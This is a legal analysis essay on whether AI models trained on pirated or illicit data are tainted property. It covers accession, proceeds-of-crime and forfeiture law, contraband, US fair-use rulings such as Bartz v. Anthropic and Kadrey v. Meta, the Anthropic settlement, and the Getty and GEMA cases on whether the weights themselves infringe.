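Property law has old rules for a person who makes something new from another's materials. Roman lawyers called this specification, and common-law courts usually deal with it under accession, the wider set of rules on adding labour or materials to another person's property. The Emperor Justinian's compromise between two schools of jurists gave the new thing to its maker if nobody could turn it back into its materials. Wine made from another person's grapes therefore belonged to the winemaker, while a cup made from another person's silver belonged to the owner of the silver. A model would be like the wine, since nobody can turn the weights back into the training data.

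The best-known American case is *Wetherbee v. Green* (1871). Wetherbee cut ash trees on Green's land, believing he had permission, and made them into barrel hoops. The standing timber was worth about $25 and the hoops about $700. Green wanted the hoops. The Michigan Supreme Court held that the comparison of values mattered more than how far the wood had changed physically. If Wetherbee had acted in good faith, he could keep the hoops and pay Green for the timber. The trial judge had refused to hear Wetherbee's evidence of good faith, so the court ordered a new trial.

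A person who knowingly takes the materials gets no such protection. New York's highest court held in *Silsbury v. McCoon* (1850) that whiskey made from knowingly taken corn belonged to the owner of the corn. The U.S. Supreme Court was equally strict with an innocent buyer in *Wooden-Ware Co. v. United States* (1882). Trespassers had knowingly cut government timber worth 25 cents a cord where it lay and hauled it to a town where it was worth $3.50. The company that bought it there had to pay the government the full $3.50 a cord.

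For the invented company, the result under these rules depends heavily on the value of each book and on whether the developer honestly believed its copies were lawful. If an ordinary copy of each pirated book would have cost $10, the 300,000 books would be worth $3 million. The $100 million model would be worth 33 times as much, which is close to the ratio in *Wetherbee*, and a developer with that honest belief would keep the model and pay $3 million. But at the $3,000 a book paid in the Anthropic settlement, the books would be worth $900 million, nine times the value of the model, and the comparison would no longer favour the developer.

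The outcome also depends on what the developer knew. If it knew it was using a pirate library, it could not rely on *Wetherbee*. Under *Silsbury*, the authors might claim the whole model, although their books supplied 0.2% of its training text, and under *Wooden-Ware* the second company might have to pay for the model twice. A court would have good reason to hesitate before applying either case, because in both, essentially all the material in the product had come from the claimant. German law would be more lenient to the developer. Under section 950 of the Civil Code, a person who makes a new thing from another's materials becomes its owner, even if he stole them, unless his work is worth much less than the materials. If he becomes the owner, he must compensate the former owner of the materials.

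All these rules are for cases where making the new thing used up the old one. Green could not have his trees back, so the court had to decide who should have the hoops. Training doesn't use up the books, and giving their owners the model would not restore anything they lost. *Wetherbee* is therefore better as an analogy for remedies, where a court may also weigh good faith and the developer's own contribution, than as a rule about who owns the weights.

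### The rightholders' case

Rightholders' groups nevertheless often describe pirated training data as stolen goods. Keith Kupferschmid heads the Copyright Alliance, an American group that represents copyright owners. In September 2026 he published a four-part series on AI companies' use of pirated works, *AI's Piracy Problem*, whose first part is subtitled "You Can't Build an Empire on Stolen Goods" (Kupferschmid, 2026). *Senate Hearing 119-202*, the record of a 2025 U.S. Senate hearing, includes the opening statement that "AI companies are training their models on stolen material, period." *Why AI's use of shadow libraries should alarm us all*, by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, warns that courts might excuse "trafficking in stolen goods" as fair use.

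The comparison has some moral force. These companies could have bought many of the books but chose to take them from sites they knew were illegal. Someone who resells a stolen violin also profits by not paying what an honest dealer would have paid for it.

But the legal argument that the Copyright Alliance builds on this comparison belongs to copyright law. *You Can't Steal Your Way to Fair Use* (Kupferschmid, 2026), the last part of the series, discusses "unclean hands", the doctrine that a court may refuse equitable relief to a party who behaved wrongfully in the same matter. In a brief filed the next month in the New York litigation against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argued that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. If judges agreed, developers would find it harder to defend against infringement claims. Authors whose works were pirated would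 still not own the model, and a person who bought it would not be handling stolen goods.

Opponents dispute even the narrower argument. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in the headings of its brief in another AI copyright case that making fair use depend on where data came from would undermine established rights (EFF, 2026). The U.S. Supreme Court already answered the property question in *Dowling*. It acknowledged that people may loosely connect infringement with wrongful taking, but held that infringement involves a more complex set of interests than ordinary theft. Infringement is a separate wrong, with its own defences and its own, sometimes severe, penalties.

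No court appears to have treated a model's weights as stolen property because of the data used to train it, though plaintiffs have used the language of theft. *Google Gets Tweaked AI Data-Scraping Complaint Axed* (Konnath, 2024) reports that in June 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action accusing Google of stealing private and copyrighted information to train its chatbot. The judge left the plaintiffs free to try again and pointed to a recent ruling for Microsoft and OpenAI in a similar case.

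## Proceeds of crime, forfeiture and contraband

The law on proceeds of crime reaches further than the law of theft. A prosecutor who calls a model stolen goods has to show that it is the thing somebody took, or a legal substitute for it. Under the law on proceeds of crime, it is enough that somebody gained the model from a crime. The usual example is a house bought with drug money, which the government can take even though nobody stole it.

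### What counts as proceeds

The UK's *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* defines "criminal property" as property that is a person's benefit from criminal conduct, or that represents such a benefit "in whole or part and whether directly or indirectly", if the accused knows or suspects this. English courts have set a low threshold for suspicion, requiring only that the person think there is a more than fanciful possibility that the fact exists. The main offences cover almost any dealing with criminal property. A textbook's *Additional chapter money laundering* lists concealing, transferring, acquiring, using and possessing it.

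A person benefits from a crime by obtaining property "as a result of or in connection with" it, even if the property is also connected with something else. The property can be intangible. Someone who saves money through a crime, for instance by not paying for books, benefits by the amount saved. The holder of criminal property need not have committed the crime, so a company that bought a model from its trainer could hold criminal property too.

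American law relies heavily on forfeiture, which means that the government takes property because of its link to a crime. Section 981 of Title 18, the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, lets the government sue for property that "constitutes or is derived from proceeds traceable to" any of a long list of crimes. It can do so without convicting anyone. A separate provision, section 2323, the U.S. Code's *Forfeiture, destruction, and restitution*, deals with copyright and trade secret crimes. It covers three kinds of property:

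- articles that it is a crime to make or traffic in, such as certain infringing copies
- property that somebody used "in any manner or part to commit or facilitate" the crime
- property "constituting or derived from any proceeds obtained directly or indirectly" from the crime.

A judge who sentences somebody for one of these crimes must order the forfeiture of such property.

The American money laundering offences are narrower than the British ones. Under section 1956 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person must carry out a "financial transaction" with what they know to be the proceeds of a felony, and must either intend something further, such as promoting more crime, or know that the transaction is meant to hide where the proceeds came from. Section 1957 has no such extra requirement, but it covers only bank transfers and similar dealings in more than $10,000 of "criminally derived property".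 A company that merely keeps a model on its servers, or runs it to answer customers' questions, commits neither offence, whereas in Britain possession or use can be enough.

### Is there a crime?

Many illicit ways of obtaining data are only civil wrongs. A developer that trains on data in breach of its licence may owe damages, but breach of contract is not a crime. Collecting personal data without a legal basis usually leads to a regulator's fine. A developer that picks up leaked source code in good faith, as in Winston & Strawn's example, does not commit the federal crime of trade secret theft, which requires knowledge and intent.

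Copyright infringement is a crime in the United States only if it is wilful and meets one of three further conditions. One is that the infringer acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, and another is that it copied works with a total retail value above $1,000 within 180 days. The invented company would easily meet the first, because it downloaded 300,000 books to build a product. It would probably also meet the second, since the books would be worth $3 million at $10 each.

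Wilfulness is harder to prove. Most courts require that the defendant knew it was breaking the law, and evidence of copying alone is not enough. A company could argue it honestly believed that copying books for training was fair use, a question on which federal judges have disagreed. Internal messages in which staff called the source illegal would weaken that defence. Prosecutors also have only five years to bring charges. By December 2026 they could no longer charge a download made before December 2021, although later copying of the same files could be a new offence.

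In the UK, a business commits an offence if it possesses an infringing copy with a view to infringing the copyright further, and knows or has reason to believe that the copy is infringing. This appears to cover a company that keeps a pirate library for training in Britain. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, conduct abroad also counts as criminal if it would have been a crime in the UK. The Act makes an exception for some less serious conduct that was lawful where it took place, which could matter if an American court had found the training to be fair use.

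Hacking is the clearest case, because breaking into a computer to copy a private database is a crime in both countries, and 18 U.S.C. § 982 requires a U.S. judge to order forfeiture of the proceeds after a conviction for it. But in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states held that scraping pages anyone can visit probably does not breach the federal hacking statute, even when the website objects.

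### Does the model come from the crime?

If a jury convicted the hypothetical company of wilfully downloading the books, the immediate product of the crime would be a collection of files. A prosecutor seeking forfeiture of the model would have to argue that it is "derived from" those files, or that the company obtained it "indirectly" from the crime.

The other two categories in section 2323 give the government a weaker basis for forfeiting the model. The model cannot have been a tool for the download, because it did not exist yet. The government could more easily seize the computers the company used, although in a civil case it must show a "substantial connection" between a tool and the crime. The model is an illegal article only if the weights are themselves infringing copies.

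Under the "but for" test that American courts have often used, property is proceeds of a crime if the defendant would not have obtained it without committing the crime. For a model, the result depends on how a court describes the property. If the property is this exact file of 8 billion numbers, the company would not have it without the crime, because the books affected most of the adjustments during training. But by that reasoning a developer could lose its whole model over a single pirated page, since almost any change to the training text alters some of the weights.

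A court could instead ask whether the company would have had a model of similar quality without the books. It probably would, because 99.8% of the text came from other sources. The government could then claim only the value that the books added to the model. This approach is more sensible, but it requires evidence of how much the books influenced the model, and researchers have directly measured this kind of influence only in small models.

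The British wording favours a prosecutor more. The company need only have obtained the model "in connection with" the crime, even if it also did so by hiring engineers and buying chips. Read literally, the wording could cover the whole model, but no court appears to have decided whether it does.

### A small dirty share

Proceeds-of-crime law has rules for mixed property, but legislators and judges developed them mainly for money. Under the British laundering offences, property counts as criminal if it represents a benefit from crime even "in part". In the tax evasion case *R v William* (2013), the Court of Appeal treated all of the undeclared turnover as criminal property, although the gain from the crime was only the unpaid tax. By analogy, a whole model might be criminal property even if only 0.2% of its training text was illicitly obtained.

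Under this rule, banks could not safely release the clean part of a mixed account. In 2023 Parliament exempted banks and other regulated businesses that hold back property worth at least as much as the criminal part. Ordinary AI developers are not regulated businesses in this sense, so they could not rely on the exemption.

The British authorities can also sue to recover property without a conviction, but the 2002 Act then allows them to recover only the portion of a mixed asset that is attributable to the crime. If that portion were measured by the number of tokens, they could recover $200,000 of the $100 million model.

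The law firm page *Money Laundering Forfeiture under 18 U.S.C. § 981* discusses *United States v. Huber* (2005), in which a U.S. appeals court held that adding clean money does not make a laundering transaction lawful. Another statute, 18 U.S.C. § 984, makes mixed money easier to take. For a year after the crime, the government can take cash, bank deposits or precious metals without showing that they are the same dollars or gold. The section does not cover other property, so the government would have to trace the crime into the model. It could not separate out the tainted part, as it could with a bank balance, because each weight reflects many different texts.

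The US Constitution's ban on excessive fines limits how much the government can take through forfeiture. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture*, the ban applies to civil forfeitures that courts regard as punishment. An owner can ask the judge to compare the forfeiture with the seriousness of the crime, and the judge must reduce it if it is "grossly disproportional". The Supreme Court applied this test in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), where a traveller had failed to declare $357,144 that he was taking out of the country. The Court would not let the government keep all of it when the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000.

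The invented company could argue that forfeiting a $100 million model would be unconstitutional because the loss is out of proportion to taking $3 million worth of books. The prosecutor could weaken that argument by pointing out that Congress allows civil damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or up to $45 billion for 300,000 books.

### Buyers and other later holders

In the United States, the government's title to forfeitable property dates from the crime. If a model is forfeitable, it therefore remains so after a sale, unless the new owner has a defence. This rule is closer than anything in the law of theft to the idea that a model stays tainted when it changes hands.

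An innocent buyer has a defence in civil cases. The government cannot take property from a person who proves that he or she bought it in good faith, paid for it, and "did not know and was reasonably without cause to believe" that it was subject to forfeiture. The second company, which paid $100 million and knew nothing of the pirate library, would probably succeed, though it would have more difficulty if newspapers had already reported the piracy or authors had already sued.

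People who download a model's weights for free are in a weaker position than buyers, because the defence for later owners generally requires payment. It is uncertain whether the government could forfeit their copies, because each copy is a new file that the government would have to trace back to the crime.

In Britain, a buyer who suspects nothing commits no laundering offence. A buyer who suspects a crime can still defend a charge of acquiring, using or possessing the model by showing that it paid an adequate price, but that payment does not automatically protect people who receive the model later. The Court of Appeal made this point in 2024, when the World Uyghur Congress challenged a refusal to investigate imports of cotton allegedly produced with forced labour in China. The civil recovery rules protect buyers better, because the authorities can no longer recover property once somebody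 has paid for it in good faith and without notice of the crime.

### Taking the model or taking its value

A court can also leave the model alone and order the company to pay what it gained, as British courts do when they make a confiscation order after a conviction. In *R v Waya* (2012), the defendant had bought a London flat for £775,000 with the help of a £465,000 mortgage obtained by lying about his earnings. He later repaid the lender in full. The trial judge ordered him to pay £1.54 million. The UK Supreme Court cut this to £392,400, which was 60% of the flat's rise in value, because the mortgage had covered 60% of the price.

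*Waya* is a good guide to how a British court might deal with a model. The company would keep the model and pay an amount equal to the share of its value that came from the crime. That share would be harder to calculate than in a mortgage case, where the contract states the size of the loan, because a court cannot tell from the weights how much the books contributed.

American judges can reach a similar result after a conviction. They must order forfeiture of other assets, up to the value of the forfeitable property, if the defendant has mixed that property with other property "which cannot be divided without difficulty", a description that fits a trained model well.

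The amount may depend on how a court classifies the business. If the court treats it as an unlawful activity, section 981 does not limit proceeds to profit, so the government could claim the full $100 million that the hypothetical company received for its model. If the court treats it as the sale of lawful goods in an illegal manner, the company could deduct its direct costs. An appeals court applied this second rule to Joseph Nacchio, the former head of the telephone company Qwest, who had sold shares on inside information. If training costs qualified as direct costs, the hypothetical company could deduct $10 million.

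No prosecutor is publicly known to have sought forfeiture of a model's weights because of their training data. The statutes would allow an attempt, most plausibly against a company that hacked a database and trained a model almost entirely on it. If pirated text were only a small share of a general model's training data, a prosecutor would have good reason to seek money instead of the weights.

### Contraband

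Contraband is property that is illegal to possess, even for someone who acquired it honestly. The American innocent-owner defence does not apply to it. If a model were contraband, everyone who held a copy could lose it, including those who had paid for it. The most serious candidate is a model connected with child sexual abuse material.

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a thing, including an AI model, that is "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years. Holders have a defence if they prove that they neither knew what the thing was nor had cause to suspect it.

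The offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the model to produce. Training data can be evidence of that purpose. The UK Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet describes offenders who train ordinary models further on large numbers of abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. A model that somebody adapted to produce abuse images would be illegal even if they used only lawful pictures to adapt it. The offence would not cover a general model whose developer had unknowingly included a few abuse images in its training data. The Home Office says the offence will not criminalise AI developers.

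The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect that June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Its provisions on image generators were still not in force in late August.

American federal law deals mainly with the abuse images themselves. American and British law both define an image to include stored data "capable of conversion" into one. If a model had memorised an abuse image and could reproduce it, a prosecutor might argue that the weights contained the image and were illegal to possess. The Home Office evidently does not read existing British law so broadly, since its factsheet describes even models fine-tuned to generate abuse images as "not currently illegal".

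An American court can take a model because of how somebody used it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Forfeiture* explains that judges must order the forfeiture of property that offenders used, or intended to use, to commit certain child abuse image crimes. A model that an offender used to generate illegal images could qualify, even if all its training data was lawful.

LAION-5B, a public dataset compiled by the German nonprofit LAION, listed links to about 5.85 billion captioned images. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that he suspected 3,226 of its entries, or about one in 1.8 million, of leading to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

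Thiel thought the abuse images in the training data had probably influenced the models. He also noted that a model trained without such images could still generate them, by combining what it had learned about sexual activity with what it had learned about children. Whether a model was trained on abuse images is therefore a poor test of whether it is dangerous. Thiel nevertheless recommended that distributors withdraw models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless someone had added safeguards.

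LAION withdrew the dataset that month and released a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. At about the same time Runway, a company that had helped develop Stable Diffusion, took version 1.5 down from its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Other people already had copies and continued to share them. The images in the training data do not appear to have led either the British or the American government to treat those copies as contraband.

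## Whether pirated sources make the training unlawful in the United States

Copyright owners have been much more active than prosecutors. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco each ruled in a case against a company that had trained models on books from pirate sites. Both companies relied on the fair use defence. If fair use covers the training, the model is the product of lawful copying, even if the company broke the law to get the books. If the piracy defeats the defence, the training infringes copyright, and authors have a much better basis for asking a court to act against the model.

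### The four factors

The Copyright Act tells judges to consider four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the defendant used, and how substantial that part was
- the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

The defendant must prove the defence. Under the first factor, judges mainly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose or character and does not simply replace the original. A parody of a song is a standard example. The second factor usually favours novelists, because copyright protects creative writing more strongly than factual writing. The Supreme Court once called the fourth factor the most important.

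How the defendant got its copy is not one of the listed fair use factors, although judges may consider other circumstances as well. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. A company that downloads a book, stores it and trains a model on it may therefore have made several uses, each needing its own defence. The outcome depends heavily on whether the judge treats these steps together or separately.

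### Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2024, after pirating more than seven million copies of books, Anthropic began buying printed copies in bulk, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. The company put the pirated and scanned copies into a central library that it planned to keep "forever", and engineers copied selections from it to train various models.

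Anthropic argued that all this copying had a single use, training. The authors said that building the library was a separate use. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed with them on that point, and also considered the scanning separately. He reached these conclusions:

| Factor | Copies used for training | Bought books, scanned | Pirated library |
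|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Nature of the works | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For fair use | For fair use | Against |
| Market effect | For fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative". He compared the models to a reader who studies good books and then writes something different. The authors objected that Anthropic could have used other books, or none. Alsup accepted that the company could have hired writers to produce examples or paid for more rounds of training, but held that copying need only be reasonably necessary. The authors also argued that training would lead to a large number of competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would have the same effect, and that copyright does not protect authors from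 this kind of competition.

The pirated library had no such justification. Anthropic had taken books it could have bought, and each download replaced a sale. It also kept copies after deciding never to train on them. Anthropic argued that the eventual training excused the downloads, but Alsup ruled that a later fair use could not justify an earlier infringement.

Alsup judged the training separately from Anthropic's copying of books for its library, so the piracy did not make the model unlawful. He held that the training was fair use whether the copies came from pirated files or purchased books. He assumed that the finished models contained compressed copies of the books, but treated those copies as part of the same transformative use. Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library copies, and buying a book later would not cancel its liability for having pirated it.

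In *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*, the Authors Guild objected to treating training on pirated books as fair use. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic had to download those files before training on them. But under Alsup's approach, the company is still liable for the download, even though the model itself is not restricted.

This protection depends heavily on what users can get the model to output. The plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing copy, and Anthropic ran filters to prevent it. Alsup said that infringing outputs would make a different case, which authors remained free to bring. Ahmed and colleagues extracted nearly a whole novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so another plaintiff might have stronger evidence.

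### Kadrey v. Meta

Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) two days later. Meta had first tried to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. The company found that individual authors, not publishers, generally held the necessary rights. In October 2022 it had downloaded the pirate library Library Genesis to test whether books were useful for training. The following spring, after the matter reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, the company decided to train on the pirated files. Its downloads included at least 666 copies of books by the thirteen authors who sued.

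Chhabria agreed that downloading and training were different uses but, expressly disagreeing with Alsup, held that a court must judge a download in light of its ultimate purpose. Every download the authors identified was meant for training, so he treated the downloading as transformative too. In his view, ruling out fair use because the downloading was "piracy" assumed the answer.

Some of the difference between the two rulings comes from the facts. Anthropic kept a permanent library for any future use, while the evidence against Meta showed only training and preparation for it. The judges disagree on the law when a developer downloads a book, trains on it and deletes it immediately. Alsup doubted that such a developer could ever justify taking a book it could have bought, though he did not have to decide. Under Chhabria's approach, the download would be lawful if the training was.

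Chhabria was much more worried about the market. He considered three ways in which training might harm authors:

- **The model reproduces their books.** Neither side's expert could get more than 50 tokens from any of the authors' works, even with prompts designed to extract them.
- **Authors lose licence fees for training.** Chhabria held that they had no right to control this market. Otherwise every unlicensed use would count as harm, and the fourth factor would always favour the copyright owner. Alsup had also refused to count lost training fees.
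- **The model floods the market with competing books.** Chhabria thought this argument would often win, even if none of the new books infringed copyright.

The evidence on reproduction fits the very low score that Cooper and colleagues found for Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. They could extract most of the first *Harry Potter* novel, so its copyright owner would have had a much stronger argument.

Chhabria called the third kind of harm market dilution. He thought large numbers of machine-written romances or spy novels could badly hurt little-known authors while having little effect on Agatha Christie's sales. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because one person with a language model can produce countless books with little effort. But the thirteen authors had barely raised the argument and had no useful evidence for it, so Meta won. The ruling covered only their claims over the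 copying and left open a separate claim that Meta had uploaded parts of their books to other users while downloading.

Chhabria would measure dilution by comparing the actual model with one trained without copyrighted books. Researchers can seldom measure the books' influence this directly for a commercial model. However, an author might not have to isolate the effect of a single book, because courts also consider under the fourth factor what would happen if many companies did the same thing.

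The dilution argument does not depend on piracy. A developer that had bought every book could lose on it, even though Meta won after using pirated books. Chhabria's approach is more favorable than Alsup's to the invented company, which trained on 300,000 pirated books, because it might excuse the downloads. It is also riskier, because the training itself would infringe if the authors proved serious dilution. A court would then still have to decide what to do about the model. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had not sought a preliminary injunction requiring Meta to retrain Llama without their books.

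### How much the source should count

The simplest argument that piracy makes the training unlawful is that only someone with an authorised copy can claim fair use. A federal appeals court suggested this rule in *Atari v. Nintendo* (1992). Judge Chhabria concluded that the court had misread earlier cases, and he refused to hold that Meta's use of pirate libraries automatically entitled the authors to win.

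Knowingly using a pirate site may show bad faith and so weaken a developer's claim of fair use, but the law on this is unsettled. The federal appeals court for the western states has said that a person claiming fair use must act in good faith, but in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) the Supreme Court doubted that bad faith matters at all. Neither Alsup nor Chhabria relied on bad faith. Courts have good reason to be cautious about considering it, since a developer's motives do not change how much its model competes with the books. Bad faith can still increase damages by showing that the infringement was wilful.

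Chhabria identified a better reason to consider the source. A company's downloads could contribute to infringement by other people if they helped a pirate library survive, for instance by bringing it advertising revenue. That would harm authors whatever the company later did with the files. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had no evidence that this had happened.

The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in its 2025 report on training that knowing use of pirated works should weigh against fair use but should not decide the question by itself. The Copyright Alliance wants the New York court hearing the OpenAI cases to give the use of pirated works more weight. That court does not have to follow either of the California rulings. European Union law deals with the source more directly, because its exception for text and data mining requires lawful access to the work.

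### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, lost in court to Thomson Reuters even though it had not used a pirate site. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a service that adds headnotes to court opinions. Each headnote is an editor's short summary of one point of law. Ross asked for a licence to train its search tool on Westlaw material, and Thomson Reuters refused.

Ross then bought "Bulk Memos", sets of legal questions and answers, from another company, LegalEase, and used them in its training data. According to the law firm Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), LegalEase had distilled the memos from Westlaw's headnotes. The finished tool answered users' questions with language from judicial opinions, which are not under copyright.

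The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, changed his mind about the case and ruled in February 2025 that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use, as the ABA Journal reported. He stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, which writes new text. A few months later, in *Bartz*, Alsup relied on this difference when he declined to follow the ruling.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld Bibas's decision on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were creative enough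 for copyright, and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, hoping to compete directly with Thomson Reuters.

The ruling shows that training can infringe even when the finished product does not reproduce the works. In *Bartz*, the fact that the outputs did not reproduce the books helped Anthropic because its models served a very different purpose from the books. Ross's tool also gave users no headnotes, but it was meant to do the same job as Westlaw. Thomson Reuters had argued that Ross acted in bad faith by getting the material through LegalEase, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* (2026). But direct competition with Westlaw would count against Ross however it had obtained the data.

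Critics objected that the headnotes should not have been protected at all. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect wording if there are very few ways to express the idea. A headnote that closely restates a judge's point of law might fall under this rule, in which case Ross would not have needed a fair use defense. Dave Hansen, in the Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), argued that the court got merger wrong and did "a disservice to fair use".

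Rightholders welcomed the decision. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, titled his analysis *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. He is probably right about products that compete closely with their training data, such as a chatbot trained on news articles and sold as a news service. The ruling is a weaker guide to a general model that is trained on novels but also used to write code and draft emails. It also doesn't bind courts in California or New York, where authors have brought many of the main cases.

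### What the Bartz settlement covers

Anthropic settled with the authors before the trial over its pirated library, so no appeals court reviewed Alsup's ruling. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), filed on 20 July. The settlement pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each before fees and costs. By April 2026, copyright owners had claimed payment for 91.3% of the works.

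The list covers far fewer works than the seven million copies Anthropic downloaded, partly because some copies were duplicates. A book also qualified only if it had a standard identification number and its owner had registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office in time.

The hypothetical company would owe $900 million only if all 300,000 of its books qualified. Anthropic paid for only about seven works per hundred pirated copies. At that rate, the company would owe about $60 million, which it could pay by selling the model. That estimate is probably too low, because some of Anthropic's pirated copies were duplicates rather than books that failed to qualify. Still, whether a company survives such a claim could depend on how many of the books are registered.

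The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but lets it keep its models. One author asked for the models to be deleted, and Judge Martínez-Olguín replied that this went beyond the remedies available under the settlement. She did not decide whether a court could order deletion after a trial, which would raise separate questions about the power to order infringing copies destroyed.

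She also cited Anthropic's statement that it had kept Library Genesis and its other large pirate library out of its commercial language models. Alsup had described training on portions of both libraries, and the statement does not rule out their use in models that Anthropic never released. It also doesn't mention Books3, another source of Anthropic's training data. The settlement covers works in Books3 only if they also appear on the settlement's list.

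In the Bartz v. Anthropic settlement, copyright owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading, copying and training, but only for works on the settlement's list. They kept any claims about what its models produce, and about anything the company did on or after 25 August 2025. If a court held that a model's weights contain a copy of a listed book, the book's copyright owner could therefore argue that Anthropic makes a new infringing copy each time it duplicates the weights. The approval order does not address that argument.

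The court accepted 350 timely requests to opt out of the settlement, covering 1,802 works. Some of the authors and publishers who opted out are continuing separate suits against Anthropic, according to Outlook Business' *A US federal judge granted final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement*. The settlement does not bind them, so they can still ask a court for an order against a model.

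## Whether the weights are themselves an infringing copy

The Anthropic settlement left open the argument that duplicating a model's weights copies any book they contain. That argument would apply to anyone who copies the weights, which developers do routinely. A company that runs a model for its customers loads it onto many machines, and a company that publishes its weights lets thousands of people download them.

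This makes copyright the most far-reaching ground for finding a model unlawful. In the United States, the owner would have three years to sue over each new copy of the weights. American and British law hold people liable for copying even if they did not know they were infringing. A German court will order an innocent infringer to stop, but will award damages only if the infringer was at least negligent. The second company in the worked example, which bought its model in good faith, could infringe by installing it on its own servers.

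Oddly for a theory of taint, the argument doesn't depend on how the developer got the book. A model can memorise a novel as easily from a purchased copy as from a pirated one, and if a pirated book left no recoverable text, the weights don't contain a copy of it. The source matters only when the developer needs a defence. Verfassungsblog (2025) treats separately whether EU law permits the training and whether the finished model is itself an illegal copy.

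### Getty Images v Stability AI

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers, a week apart, on whether a model's weights can be an infringing copy. In the London case, the photo agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on Getty's pictures. Getty dropped its claim over the training because it could not show that any of it took place in the UK. It also dropped its copyright claim over the generator's outputs, after Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

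Getty's remaining copyright claim was that Stable Diffusion itself was an "infringing copy". Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person infringes copyright by importing or distributing an infringing copy if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. An imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that training the model in the UK would have involved copying Getty's photographs, so the model qualified even if it no longer contained any of them.

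This was a pure argument for taint, because the model's legal status would depend on how it was made. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected it on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an intangible thing such as a file of weights could be an "article", but held that an infringing copy must actually be a copy. In an earlier case, an English judge had treated a memory chip as an infringing copy while it briefly held a copied video game. Training had altered Stable Diffusion's weights, but they had never stored Getty's photographs.

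Getty took the point to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court had apparently not ruled by early December. If it upholds the decision, a model trained abroad on pirated data will not be an infringing copy in Britain merely because of that training.

### How a Munich court found six songs in a model

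In the Munich case, *GEMA v OpenAI*, the claimant was a German collecting society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers. GEMA showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs in reply to short, ordinary requests. According to Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, the court decided that memorising the lyrics in the weights was an act of reproduction under EU copyright law, and that producing them for users was a further infringement.

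The same judges explained their reasoning at greater length in GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose generator turns written prompts into songs. Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026) covers five complete songs and the refrain of a sixth. GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the original lyrics, the title and a general style, such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno returns two recordings for every prompt.

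| Work | Identical prompts | Recordings produced |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain) | 4 | 8 |

GEMA submitted one recording of each work as evidence and claimed rights only in the music. The lyrics in the recordings had come from the prompt, so they did not show that the model's weights contained a copy of them.

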